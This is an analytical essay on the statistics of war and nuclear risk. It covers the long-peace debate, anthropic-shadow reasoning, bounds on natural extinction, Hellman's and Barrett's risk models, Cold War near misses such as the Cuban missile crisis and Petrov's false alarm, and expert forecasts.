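Wars in general have a much longer record. Lewis Fry Richardson studied wars between states from 1820 to 1945 and thought that their sizes followed a power law. He also thought that they broke out at random at a constant average rate, so a long peace made the next war neither more nor less likely. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tests both claims with modern methods and finds that they hold up well.

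Under Richardson's law, the probability of a war that kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α). Clauset estimates α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset calculates that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that there were no longer any giants.

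The psychologist Steven Pinker was more hopeful in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), arguing that most kinds of violence, including war, have declined over the centuries. The period since 1945, which scholars call the "long peace", is part of his case. Pinker compares wars by the share of the world's population they killed, which greatly changes their ranking. Scaled to the population of 2015, the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China rises from 13 million to about 390 million, while that of the Second World War rises from 73 million to about 230 million.

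Measuring war deaths as a share of world population makes sense for a person who wants to know how likely he is to die in a war, and for anyone worried about extinction. But Clauset objects that it is a poor way to find out whether the causes of war have changed. It relies on the assumption that wars naturally grow in proportion to world population, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has risen so fast over the past two centuries that almost any steady series of wars will appear to decline when the deaths are divided by it.

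### Has war declined?

Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in their 565 conflicts, whether or not they adjusted for population. The conflicts include civil wars and the mass killings of some dictatorships. In the unadjusted data, wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously. Sixty years without such a war is therefore unremarkable, since if these wars arrive at random, once every 93 years on average, there is a 52% chance of none in any given sixty years. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data provide no evidence for or against a change.

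Cirillo later put the point more strongly in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), writing that "a relative peace of a few decades means nothing statistically". That goes slightly too far. If the true rate had halved, the chance of sixty quiet years would be 72% instead of 52%, so the quiet is very weak evidence of an improvement. Someone who doubted the improvement beforehand should still doubt it.

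Clauset's *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018) uses a narrower and more reliable dataset, the Correlates of War list of 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. It counts a war as large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and ten of these began between 1914 and 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

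To see whether chance could explain this, he kept the date of each war but gave it a size drawn at random from the list, then repeated the process many times. The underlying danger never changes in these simulated histories, yet 62% of them contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the years after 1940, and 11% contained one as violent as 1914–1939. If the danger has been constant, any hundred-year period has a 43% chance of including a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

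Clauset then extended the simulations beyond 2003 and found that the long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from luck, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if no large wars occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar conclusion from the Correlates of War data in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he found that countries started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly or less likely to escalate. He calculated that if people go on fighting 50 wars a century, there is a 13% chance that battle deaths in one war in the next hundred years will exceed 1%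 of the world's population, or at least 70 million people. He blames escalation on leaders who do not want to lose and take a series of steps that each look reasonable at the time.

The long peace may still be more than luck, because with 95 wars, only a handful of them very large, a test can detect only a dramatic change. Clauset accepts that the danger may have fallen, but argues that it cannot have fallen very far. His estimate of a wait of a century or more also uses only the dates and sizes of wars. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he says that a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait. The starting date is also disputed. Science 2.0's *The Long Peace* reports that two statisticians at the University of Oslo would begin the long peace with the Vietnam War rather than the Second World War.

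The main lesson for judging nuclear risk is that we can't infer safety from the calm since 1945, whether deterrence or something else caused it. The statistics are much less useful for estimating the chance of a war that kills billions. No war in the data came close to that size, and a curve fitted to wars with conventional weapons may not hold for a nuclear one.

### The anthropic shadow

No one can find a human extinction in their own past, whereas a third world war in 1962 would probably have left people to record it. In 2005 Tegmark, a physicist, and Bostrom argued in *Nature* that this makes survival unreliable evidence of safety. Suppose intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear. Then all observers will find that their planet has lasted at least that long, however dangerous the universe is. They concluded that the Earth's age could not rule out, at 99% confidence,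 even the possibility that catastrophes sterilise a typical cosmic neighbourhood every thousand years. They identified this as a gap in the safety case for particle colliders.

They avoided the problem by using the date when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe struck. The Earth formed late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. They calculated that the average gap between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years, at 95% confidence.

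In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named the problem the anthropic shadow and extended it to events that might or might not kill everyone, such as asteroid strikes and huge volcanic eruptions. In their main example, an eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in each period, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Survivors will tend to find few eruptions in their past, because histories with many eruptions usually end in extinction. They will see about one every 11 periods, though the true rate is 5.5 times higher than that.

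### Thomas's reply

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the figure of 5.5 but denies that survivors should multiply their estimates by it. His model is much the same. A supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability *p*, and life survives each eruption with a known probability *q*. Jack, in the *n*th generation, finds *k* eruptions in the geological record and wants to estimate *p*.

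Life's survival for *n* generations affects his estimate in two opposite ways. It is evidence that eruptions are rare, which lowers the estimate. But given that life has survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than the true rate would lead one to expect, so finding *k* of them suggests a rate higher than *k*/*n*. Thomas argues that these two effects cancel exactly, and that the shadow's defenders consider only the second.

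For example, suppose *q* is 1 in 10, and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. He is considering two possible rates, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

| | If the rate is 1 in 2 | If the rate is 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The middle row favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, the effect that Ćirković and his colleagues noticed. The top row favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together they favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. Someone who tossed a coin 11 times and got one head would have exactly as much evidence that the chance of heads was 1 in 11 rather than 1 in 2.

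The general reason is visible in the formula for the chance of *k* eruptions, none of them fatal:

*C* × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*) × *q*^*k*,

where *C* is the number of ways to arrange *k* eruptions among *n* generations. Without the last factor, this is the ordinary formula for coin tosses. The last factor, *q*^*k*, is the chance that life survives *k* eruptions, and it does not depend on *p*. Once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal tells him nothing more about how often they happen. His best estimate is simply *k*/*n*.

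### The fishing net

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from an analogy Bostrom has used. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She has learned nothing about the number of small fish, because her net could not have caught them. Similarly, it seems that Jack should learn nothing from the absence of a fatal eruption in his past, because he could not have found one.

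Thomas points out that the example depends on the unstated assumption that the size of the holes has nothing to do with the fish. Suppose instead that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this particular pond, and that Sarah knows this. The large holes are now good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though she still could not have caught one. Her conclusion should depend on everything she knows, not on whether she could have had a different catch. In Jack's case, the existence of his generation corresponds to the holes in the net. Its existence depends heavily on how often fatal eruptions happen, so his situation is like the second version of the story.

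Survivorship bias in medicine is similar. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack, since he would have found centenarians whatever they ate. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100, he would have strong evidence for the diet.

### Which assumptions about observers matter?

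The dispute is mainly about whether humanity resembles the centenarians or the young people. Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and that life survives on 10 of them in a dangerous universe and on 900 in a safe one. In both universes, everyone who is alive to ask will find that their planet survived, so someone who reasons only from that learns nothing about which universe is real. But any particular planet has a 1% chance of surviving in the dangerous universe and a 90% chance in the safe one, so someone who reasons from the survival of this planet has evidence favouring the safe universe by 90 to 1.

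Thomas defends the second way of reasoning with a story about Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth, so there is no survivorship bias in her evidence. She and Jack can share everything they know about the Earth's history. The only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes. So if Jill should trust the observed rate, Jack should too.

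A critic can still question Jill's estimate. Some philosophers think that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. Suppose one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100. Your chance of being a particular person is 1 in 10 in the first world and 1 in 100 in the second, so learning which person you are favours the smaller world by 10 to 1. Since a fatal eruption reduces the number of people who will ever live, even Jill's estimate would need adjusting on this view. The same reasoning underlies the "doomsday argument", which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than ordinary evidence suggests. Other philosophers cancel the adjustment by adding the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people.

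Thomas thinks ordinary estimates of chance should not depend on any of this. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should be 50% confident of heads, even if the toss will affect how many people are born. He admits that this principle is controversial, but the alternative would, awkwardly, make the odds on a coin depend on the size of future populations. He also complains, with some justification, that the papers on the anthropic shadow hardly discuss which assumption they rely on.

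Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow. He accepts that people are more likely to find themselves in a safe universe than a dangerous one, but only if safe universes are possible. If every Earth-like planet faces a high risk of sterilisation, there are no safer planets to compare with and all survivors are lucky. He cites work suggesting that the Earth's climate came close to freezing or overheating the whole planet several times. He worries that some catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon. The logic is sound, but it needs independent evidence that all such planets are dangerous, and our survival doesn't provide any. Close calls in the climate record are ordinary evidence, which we can weigh without a theory of observers.

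The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little difference for nuclear war, since even a very large war would probably leave survivors. Suppose, to favor the shadow argument, that a nuclear war would have left half as many people alive today, and that each possible history counts in proportion to the number of people in it. The upper limit on annual risk implied by 81 years without nuclear war then rises from 3.6% to 4.4%. If war would have left only a tenth as many people, the limit rises to 6.3%. The short record and the changes in conditions since 1945 are much greater problems.

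### The limit on natural extinction

Survival is far better evidence about natural dangers, because humanity has faced them for so long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reached the limits given earlier by using the same reasoning as in the nuclear calculation, but with 200,000 years instead of 81. The most cautious of those limits is 1 in 14,000 a year.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the anthropic shadow could undermine their result. Species may need a long time to develop language, writing and science, in which case only those with long histories could ever do the calculation. In the simplest models, this weakens the limits by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would be those that did so unusually fast, so they would have short histories, but humanity's is long. The limits fail only if science almost has to take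 about 200,000 years, with practically no chance of arriving early. The researchers thought this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas argues that the correction is unnecessary because it treats the existence of scientists as given, when that existence is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Including all the evidence returns the limits to their original values. In this case, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

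Evidence that does not depend on the survival of our own ancestors also fits the limits. Even high estimates from fossils put the mammal extinction rate at about 1.8 per million species each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

The limits cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. They still offer a rough check on claims about natural dangers that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must explain how modern conditions, such as air travel and large cities, have made natural extinction at least 14 times as likely. The limits don't apply to dangers that our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI.

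Humanity's survival for 200,000 years implies, at 95% confidence, that the risk of natural extinction is below about 0.15% per century. The same calculation for dangers that have existed only since 1945 gives a limit of about 97%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the contrast with President Kennedy's remark that the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the annual risk from natural causes. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, but the survival record since 1945 is too short to contradict them.

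## How likely is nuclear war, and what do the near misses show?

The years without nuclear war since 1945 are too few to distinguish an annual risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Analysts therefore identify the steps that could lead to nuclear war and study the occasions when some of them occurred.

### Hellman's chain

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, published a calculation of this kind in 2008. To keep it manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012) explains the calculation to students in four steps.

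| Step | Hellman's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in 50 years |
| The event becomes a major crisis | 1 in 3 | One of the three did |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10–50% | Opinions of people involved in 1962 |
| The first use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Hellman's judgement |

The first two figures give a 2% annual chance of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. Multiplying by the third gives a 0.2–1% annual chance of nuclear use, and multiplying by the fourth gives a 0.02–0.5% annual chance of full-scale war. A child who lives 78 years has a 54% chance of seeing nuclear weapons used if the annual risk stays at 1%, and a 14% chance if it stays at 0.2%.

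The three events were the arrival of American missiles in Turkey in 1961, which helped provoke the Cuban missile crisis; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. The first two steps amount to one piece of evidence, because 3/50 × 1/3 is 1/50, or one Cuban crisis in fifty years. By the usual statistical standard, a single event in fifty years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in nine years to one in 2,000. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, makes the related criticism that Hellman should have given ranges for the first two steps as well as the last two.

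The probability that a crisis leads to nuclear use is the hardest part to estimate without relying on judgement, because no state has ever used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could reply in kind. Hellman relied on the views of people involved in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled seeing no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted the two low opinions because neither man knew about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes near Cuba or took account of the battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. But Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, and his estimate was for war, which might have stayed conventional. Using Bundy's 1% as the lower end would give an annual risk of nuclear use of 0.02% to 1%.

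Hellman calls his result a lower limit because nuclear wars can also start elsewhere. But that limit may be too high, because he chose Cuba as the site of the Cold War's worst crisis, and a place chosen for that reason will tend to have an unusually bad record.

Hellman later preferred a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) rules out an annual risk of 10% because the chance of getting through sixty years without a full-scale war would then be less than 1 in 500. He also rules out 0.1%, because present policies could then last about a thousand years before such a war. That leaves a risk on the order of 1%, by which he means 0.3–3%. The historical record does exclude 10%, but only intuition excludes 0.1%. Hellman reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has asked share this intuition, but that is weak support for it.

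Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Hellman more pessimistic. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he compared the risk before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, those are annual risks of about 1.1% and 17%. Even at 17% a year, the chance of four years without nuclear use is 48%, so the absence of a nuclear attack since he wrote is little help in judging whether he was right.

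### War by false alarm

A state might also start a nuclear war because it wrongly believed one had already begun. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a fault tree for such a war between the United States and Russia.

The American warning system has three levels. When one type of sensor shows a possible attack, officers hold a first conference to examine it. If a second type of sensor also shows it, they call a more serious conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president, who decides whether to fire before the incoming missiles land. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held between 43 and 255 first-level conferences a year, and either two or none at the second level. No American false alarm is known to have reached the third level. Barrett and his colleagues assumed that the Russian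 system works in much the same way.

Across 10,000 runs of the model, each drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges of plausible values, the median estimate was a 0.9% chance of inadvertent war each year and the mean was 2%. Ninety percent of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range.

Much of the width of this range comes from steps with almost no historical record. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian scientific rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and Russia's leaders decided not to launch. Barrett and colleagues estimated the chance of a launch using the same starting belief as Laplace's rule. With only one case and no launch, this gives an average launch probability of 1 in 3, with a 90% range from about 3% to 78%. Someone who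 thinks leaders would almost never launch on such a warning can reasonably reject the upper half of the results.

The time leaders have to check a warning also matters. They might have half an hour if the missiles were coming from another continent, but almost none if a submarine had fired from close to their coast. The model also includes cases where leaders believe a false alarm in calm times. If they would do so only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the 90% range becomes 0.001–5%.

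Baum's review describes a 1985 estimate by an analyst named Marsh that unrelated false alarms from satellites and radar would coincide long enough to suggest an attack by land-based missiles only once in about 20,000 years. That is reassuring if the alarms are unrelated, but a real rocket on a harmless mission could set off both kinds of sensor at once.

Barrett and his colleagues compare their median with Hellman's 1%, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because they took their estimate of how often crises occur from Hellman, and his figure was for nuclear war from every cause. The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because some of the uncertainty affects both sides of the comparison. In the model, for example, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

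### Fourteen routes to nuclear war

Hellman's chain and the false-alarm model each cover only part of the danger. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to include every important route, and found 14. Their basic formula is

annual rate of nuclear war = λ_T × P_T + λ_F × P_F.

Here λ_T is how often a state faces a serious threat other than a nuclear attack, and P_T is the chance that it responds by striking first. In the second half, λ_F is how often a state wrongly believes that it is under nuclear attack, and P_F is the chance that it fires back. In the six routes that belong to the first half, a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting escalates, either on purpose or by accident. The other eight begin with such mistakes, which can come from faulty equipment, human error, military exercises or a nuclear explosion with some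 other cause.

A crisis can raise all four quantities at once. Baum and his colleagues also listed 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, but they refused to calculate a total because they would have had to decide how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree about that.

### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites and then invade. He kept the discovery secret for six days and settled on a naval blockade. His staff had already drafted an alternative television speech announcing that the air strikes had taken place. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

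An invasion would have been more dangerous than its supporters realised, because Soviet troops had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel one. Soviet leaders considered letting their commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, use these weapons if the Americans landed. The defence minister advised them to wait, and the order they sent forbade Pliyev to use them. But orders were a weak safeguard. Hellman thinks Pliyev almost surely had the physical means to fire the weapons without permission. On 27 October, Pliyev's deputies could not reach him and shot down an American U-2 spy plane against standing orders. Kennedy had agreed beforehand to destroy any missile site that did this, but he decided not to.

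On the same day, another U-2 got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and American fighters left Alaska to protect it, but the two groups never met. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and only the pilots' discipline controlled their use.

The most famous incident of that day involved the Soviet submarine B-59. American destroyers dropped small depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of radio contact and extremely hot inside. According to one crew member, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Baum and colleagues describe two versions of what happened next. In one, a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch and so may have prevented a nuclear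 war. In the other, Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky, who was angry and exhausted but never close to firing.

Hellman suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that if the first version is correct, a chance of about 25% that the submarine would have fired "would not be unreasonable", since one of the two officers wanted to fire. That is a guess, and it covers only the firing of the torpedo. A nuclear war would also have required Kennedy to respond with nuclear weapons, and he had just declined to use even conventional weapons in response to the loss of the U-2.

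Even without the B-59 submarine incident, the Cuban Missile Crisis is strong evidence of danger, because nuclear weapons could have been used in several separate ways at the same time, and neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew about all of them.

### Goldsboro, 1961

Early on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs developed a fuel leak and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of nearly 4 megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

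One bomb fell into a field without its parachute opening. The other went through most of the stages of a deliberate attack. Its timers started as it left the aircraft, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground it generated a firing signal. It did not explode because a switch the crew had to operate from the aircraft was still set to "safe".

In a 1969 memorandum that became public in 2013, Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded that only this simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit could credibly have closed it as the aircraft broke up. Defenders of the design reply that the other mechanisms responded as they should when a bomb falls, and that the switch existed to distinguish a deliberate drop from an accident. Searchers found the other bomb's switch pointing to "arm", but weapons engineers concluded that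 the impact had moved the indicator without completing the circuit.

Jones has the stronger argument. A near miss is still worrying if only one safeguard was left to prevent disaster and an accident could plausibly defeat it. But an explosion in North Carolina would have led to nuclear war only if the United States had mistaken it for an attack and struck back, and there was no other sign of a Soviet attack that night. This type of accident has also become much less likely. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in 1968.

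### Petrov's false alarm, 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Relations between the two countries were already bad, and three weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

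Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been only about half sure. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Even if Petrov had reported an attack, at least two more things had to go wrong before a nuclear war: senior officers had to accept the warning, and leaders had to order a launch without waiting for radar. Popular accounts often say that he saved the world, which assumes that his superiors would have fired. In 2006 the Russian mission to the United Nations said that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. Barrett and his colleagues treat the incident as roughly equal to an American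 alarm that reached the second level but not the third, where leaders decide.

Those later safeguards could be weaker in a crisis. Barrett and his colleagues cite evidence that the American command treated high tension as a warning sign in itself, so a detection by one type of sensor could be enough for it to report an attack with confidence. Russian procedures may have changed in a similar way. If the alarm that Petrov dismissed had come during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, it might have escalated much further.

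### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later, in November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. That year's exercise also included new message formats and periods of radio silence, which could have made it look less like a routine drill.

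Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of unusual activity but advised against raising the American alert level. The exercise ended on schedule.

Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders were afraid. An American intelligence review completed in 1990 and declassified in 2015 concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. It found that Perroots had made a sound decision, but by instinct and without knowing how alarmed the other side might be. A 1984 American intelligence estimate had concluded that Soviet leaders did not expect an imminent war. The historian Simon Miles, who has used the archives of the Soviet Union's allies, argues that Soviet intelligence knew it was watching an exercise.

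Able Archer is the weakest of these four cases. The Soviets did put aircraft on alert, but a cautious government would do that even if it thought an attack very unlikely. Historians have not produced evidence that Soviet leaders considered striking first, which one would want before counting the exercise as a close call.

### Luck or safeguards?

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest case for the pessimistic reading in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that nuclear forces are so complicated, and their parts so closely connected, that some accidents are unavoidable, and that adding safeguards can create new ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed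 fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study for the London institute Chatham House, examined 13 cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. It concluded that the judgement of individuals had often prevented disaster, sometimes against procedure. Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote it, has since argued that scholars and officials are overconfident about nuclear crises because they explain good outcomes by good management. He counts an outcome as lucky if it depended on something that nobody controlled. Kennedy managed the blockade of Cuba with care, but he did not know that a Soviet submarine there carried a nuclear torpedo, and he could not control whether its crew fired it.

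The French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2017) reviewed much of the same history and argued that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. In his view, people recognised the false alarms because the system gave them ways to check, and leaders stepped back from crises because they feared nuclear war. The best argument for this view is the number of incidents that didn't lead to war. One escape could easily be luck, but if each of ten independent incidents had carried a 50% chance of war, the chance of escaping all ten would be less than 1 in 1,000, so at least some of the famous close calls must have been much less close than they sound.

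The argument does not show that the near misses were all safe. If ten incidents each carried a 5% chance of war, there would still be a 60% chance that all ten ended peacefully, and a further such incident every seven years would add about 0.7 percentage points to the annual risk. There is also no sharp line between luck and a safeguard. Petrov was part of the system in the sense that the Soviet Union put him in the bunker so that a human being would judge the warnings, but another officer might not have made the same judgement.

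The list of incidents is also incomplete. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, points out that secrecy biases it and suggests that a fuller list could help set a lower limit on the risk. That would work only if researchers also judged what each incident might have led to, because a long list of alarms that officers easily dismissed could be reassuring.

### When does a near miss raise the estimate?

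Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A run of tails proves little, but it matters whether the coin fell flat at once or teetered on its edge first. His example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. Engineers could have seen the danger before the crash, because Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank.

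Concorde had repeated the first two steps many times, and data from other aircraft could have helped with the last two, but there is no comparable record of what presidents do when a nuclear torpedo sinks one of their ships. Hellman suggests using war games, some of which have ended in global nuclear war, but players know that nobody will die.

A near miss can raise or lower an estimate of risk, depending on what the analyst believed beforehand. An analyst might believe that a serious false alarm occurs once a century and that officers would wrongly pass on one in ten, which puts the annual risk of a false report reaching the leadership at 0.1%. He then learns that there were five such alarms in the past fifty years and that officers stopped all of them. He now expects an alarm every ten years, but he also trusts the officers more. If his original belief about them carried about as much weight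 as ten past cases, Bayes' theorem lowers their expected failure rate from one in ten to one in fifteen. His new estimate of the annual risk is 1/10 × 1/15, or about 0.7%, nearly seven times as high.

A colleague who already knew about the five alarms, but not how they ended, would have started from 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%, and the same news would lower her estimate to 0.7%. An incident should therefore raise the estimate more if it reveals a previously unknown route to disaster, as the discovery of B-59's torpedo did in 2002, than if it is another example of a familiar fault.

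The danger of a near miss also depends on how many more things had to go wrong and whether they were independent. A rested officer might overrule a tired one who misreads a screen, but not if both are looking at the same faulty data. An incident is more alarming if it was stopped by accident or by something unlikely to work again. If governments have since fixed the fault, as with the bombers over North Carolina, the incident is better evidence of past risk than of next year's.

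### What forecasters think

The largest recent survey of nuclear risk is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median participant spent nine hours on the study's two surveys. The median expert's answer was 5% and the median superforecaster's was 1%, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period.

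| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman's chain | Nuclear use after a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman's later estimate | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russian nuclear war | 0.9% (0.02–7%) |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | about 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | about 0.05% |

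Different definitions explain only some of the gap. A US–Russian nuclear war would probably kill more than 10 million people, yet the median for inadvertent war alone is 18 times the superforecasters' figure for wars of every kind. The superforecasters must think either that such alarms are much rarer than the model assumes or that leaders are much less likely to act on them. The second view is easy to defend, because the model's estimate of how often leaders would act was based on so little evidence.

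A median can also hide enormous disagreement. For *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) held three workshops with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. At each workshop, participants considered four imaginary crises, set in 2029, between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance that it would pass each of five further thresholds, the last being a nuclear attack on an American state.

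In one Chinese scenario, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were repeated every second, one estimate implied such a war after about eleven seconds, while another implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can easily produce such differences, even when each person's estimate for a single step is plausible. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion.

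Expertise did not explain the differences. Unlike in the larger survey, nuclear specialists were no more or less worried than professional forecasters, although a pattern would be hard to detect with only 36 people and such scattered answers. Many participants said the course of a crisis was hard to foresee, but they gave much more confident estimates than that suggests. On average, they put a 70–75% chance on a single path if the crisis ended in all-out war, though they disagreed about which path.

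Governments use such estimates anyway. Kwong and colleagues cite a report that American intelligence in autumn 2022 estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian troops surrounded its forces in Kherson. Bunn's *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2026) gives the same figure but ties it to a threat to Crimea. Russia withdrew from Kherson before its troops were surrounded, so the Kherson forecast was never tested, but it apparently helped to prompt American warnings to Moscow. Bunn also lists the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, which included the first large air battles and missile strikes between nuclear-armed states, among recent steps towards nuclear war.

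The US Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to examine whether formal risk analysis could help. Their 2023 report reviewed the methods and their limits but gave no probability of its own. While the study was under way, Hellman and Cerf debated the same question in *An existential discussion* (2021). Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, thought that numbers confuse many people and are easy to twist, and that the near misses already show that the danger is unacceptable. Hellman replied that without numbers it is hard to judge between a former defence secretary who expects deterrence to last "more or less in perpetuity" and another who expects it to destroy nations.

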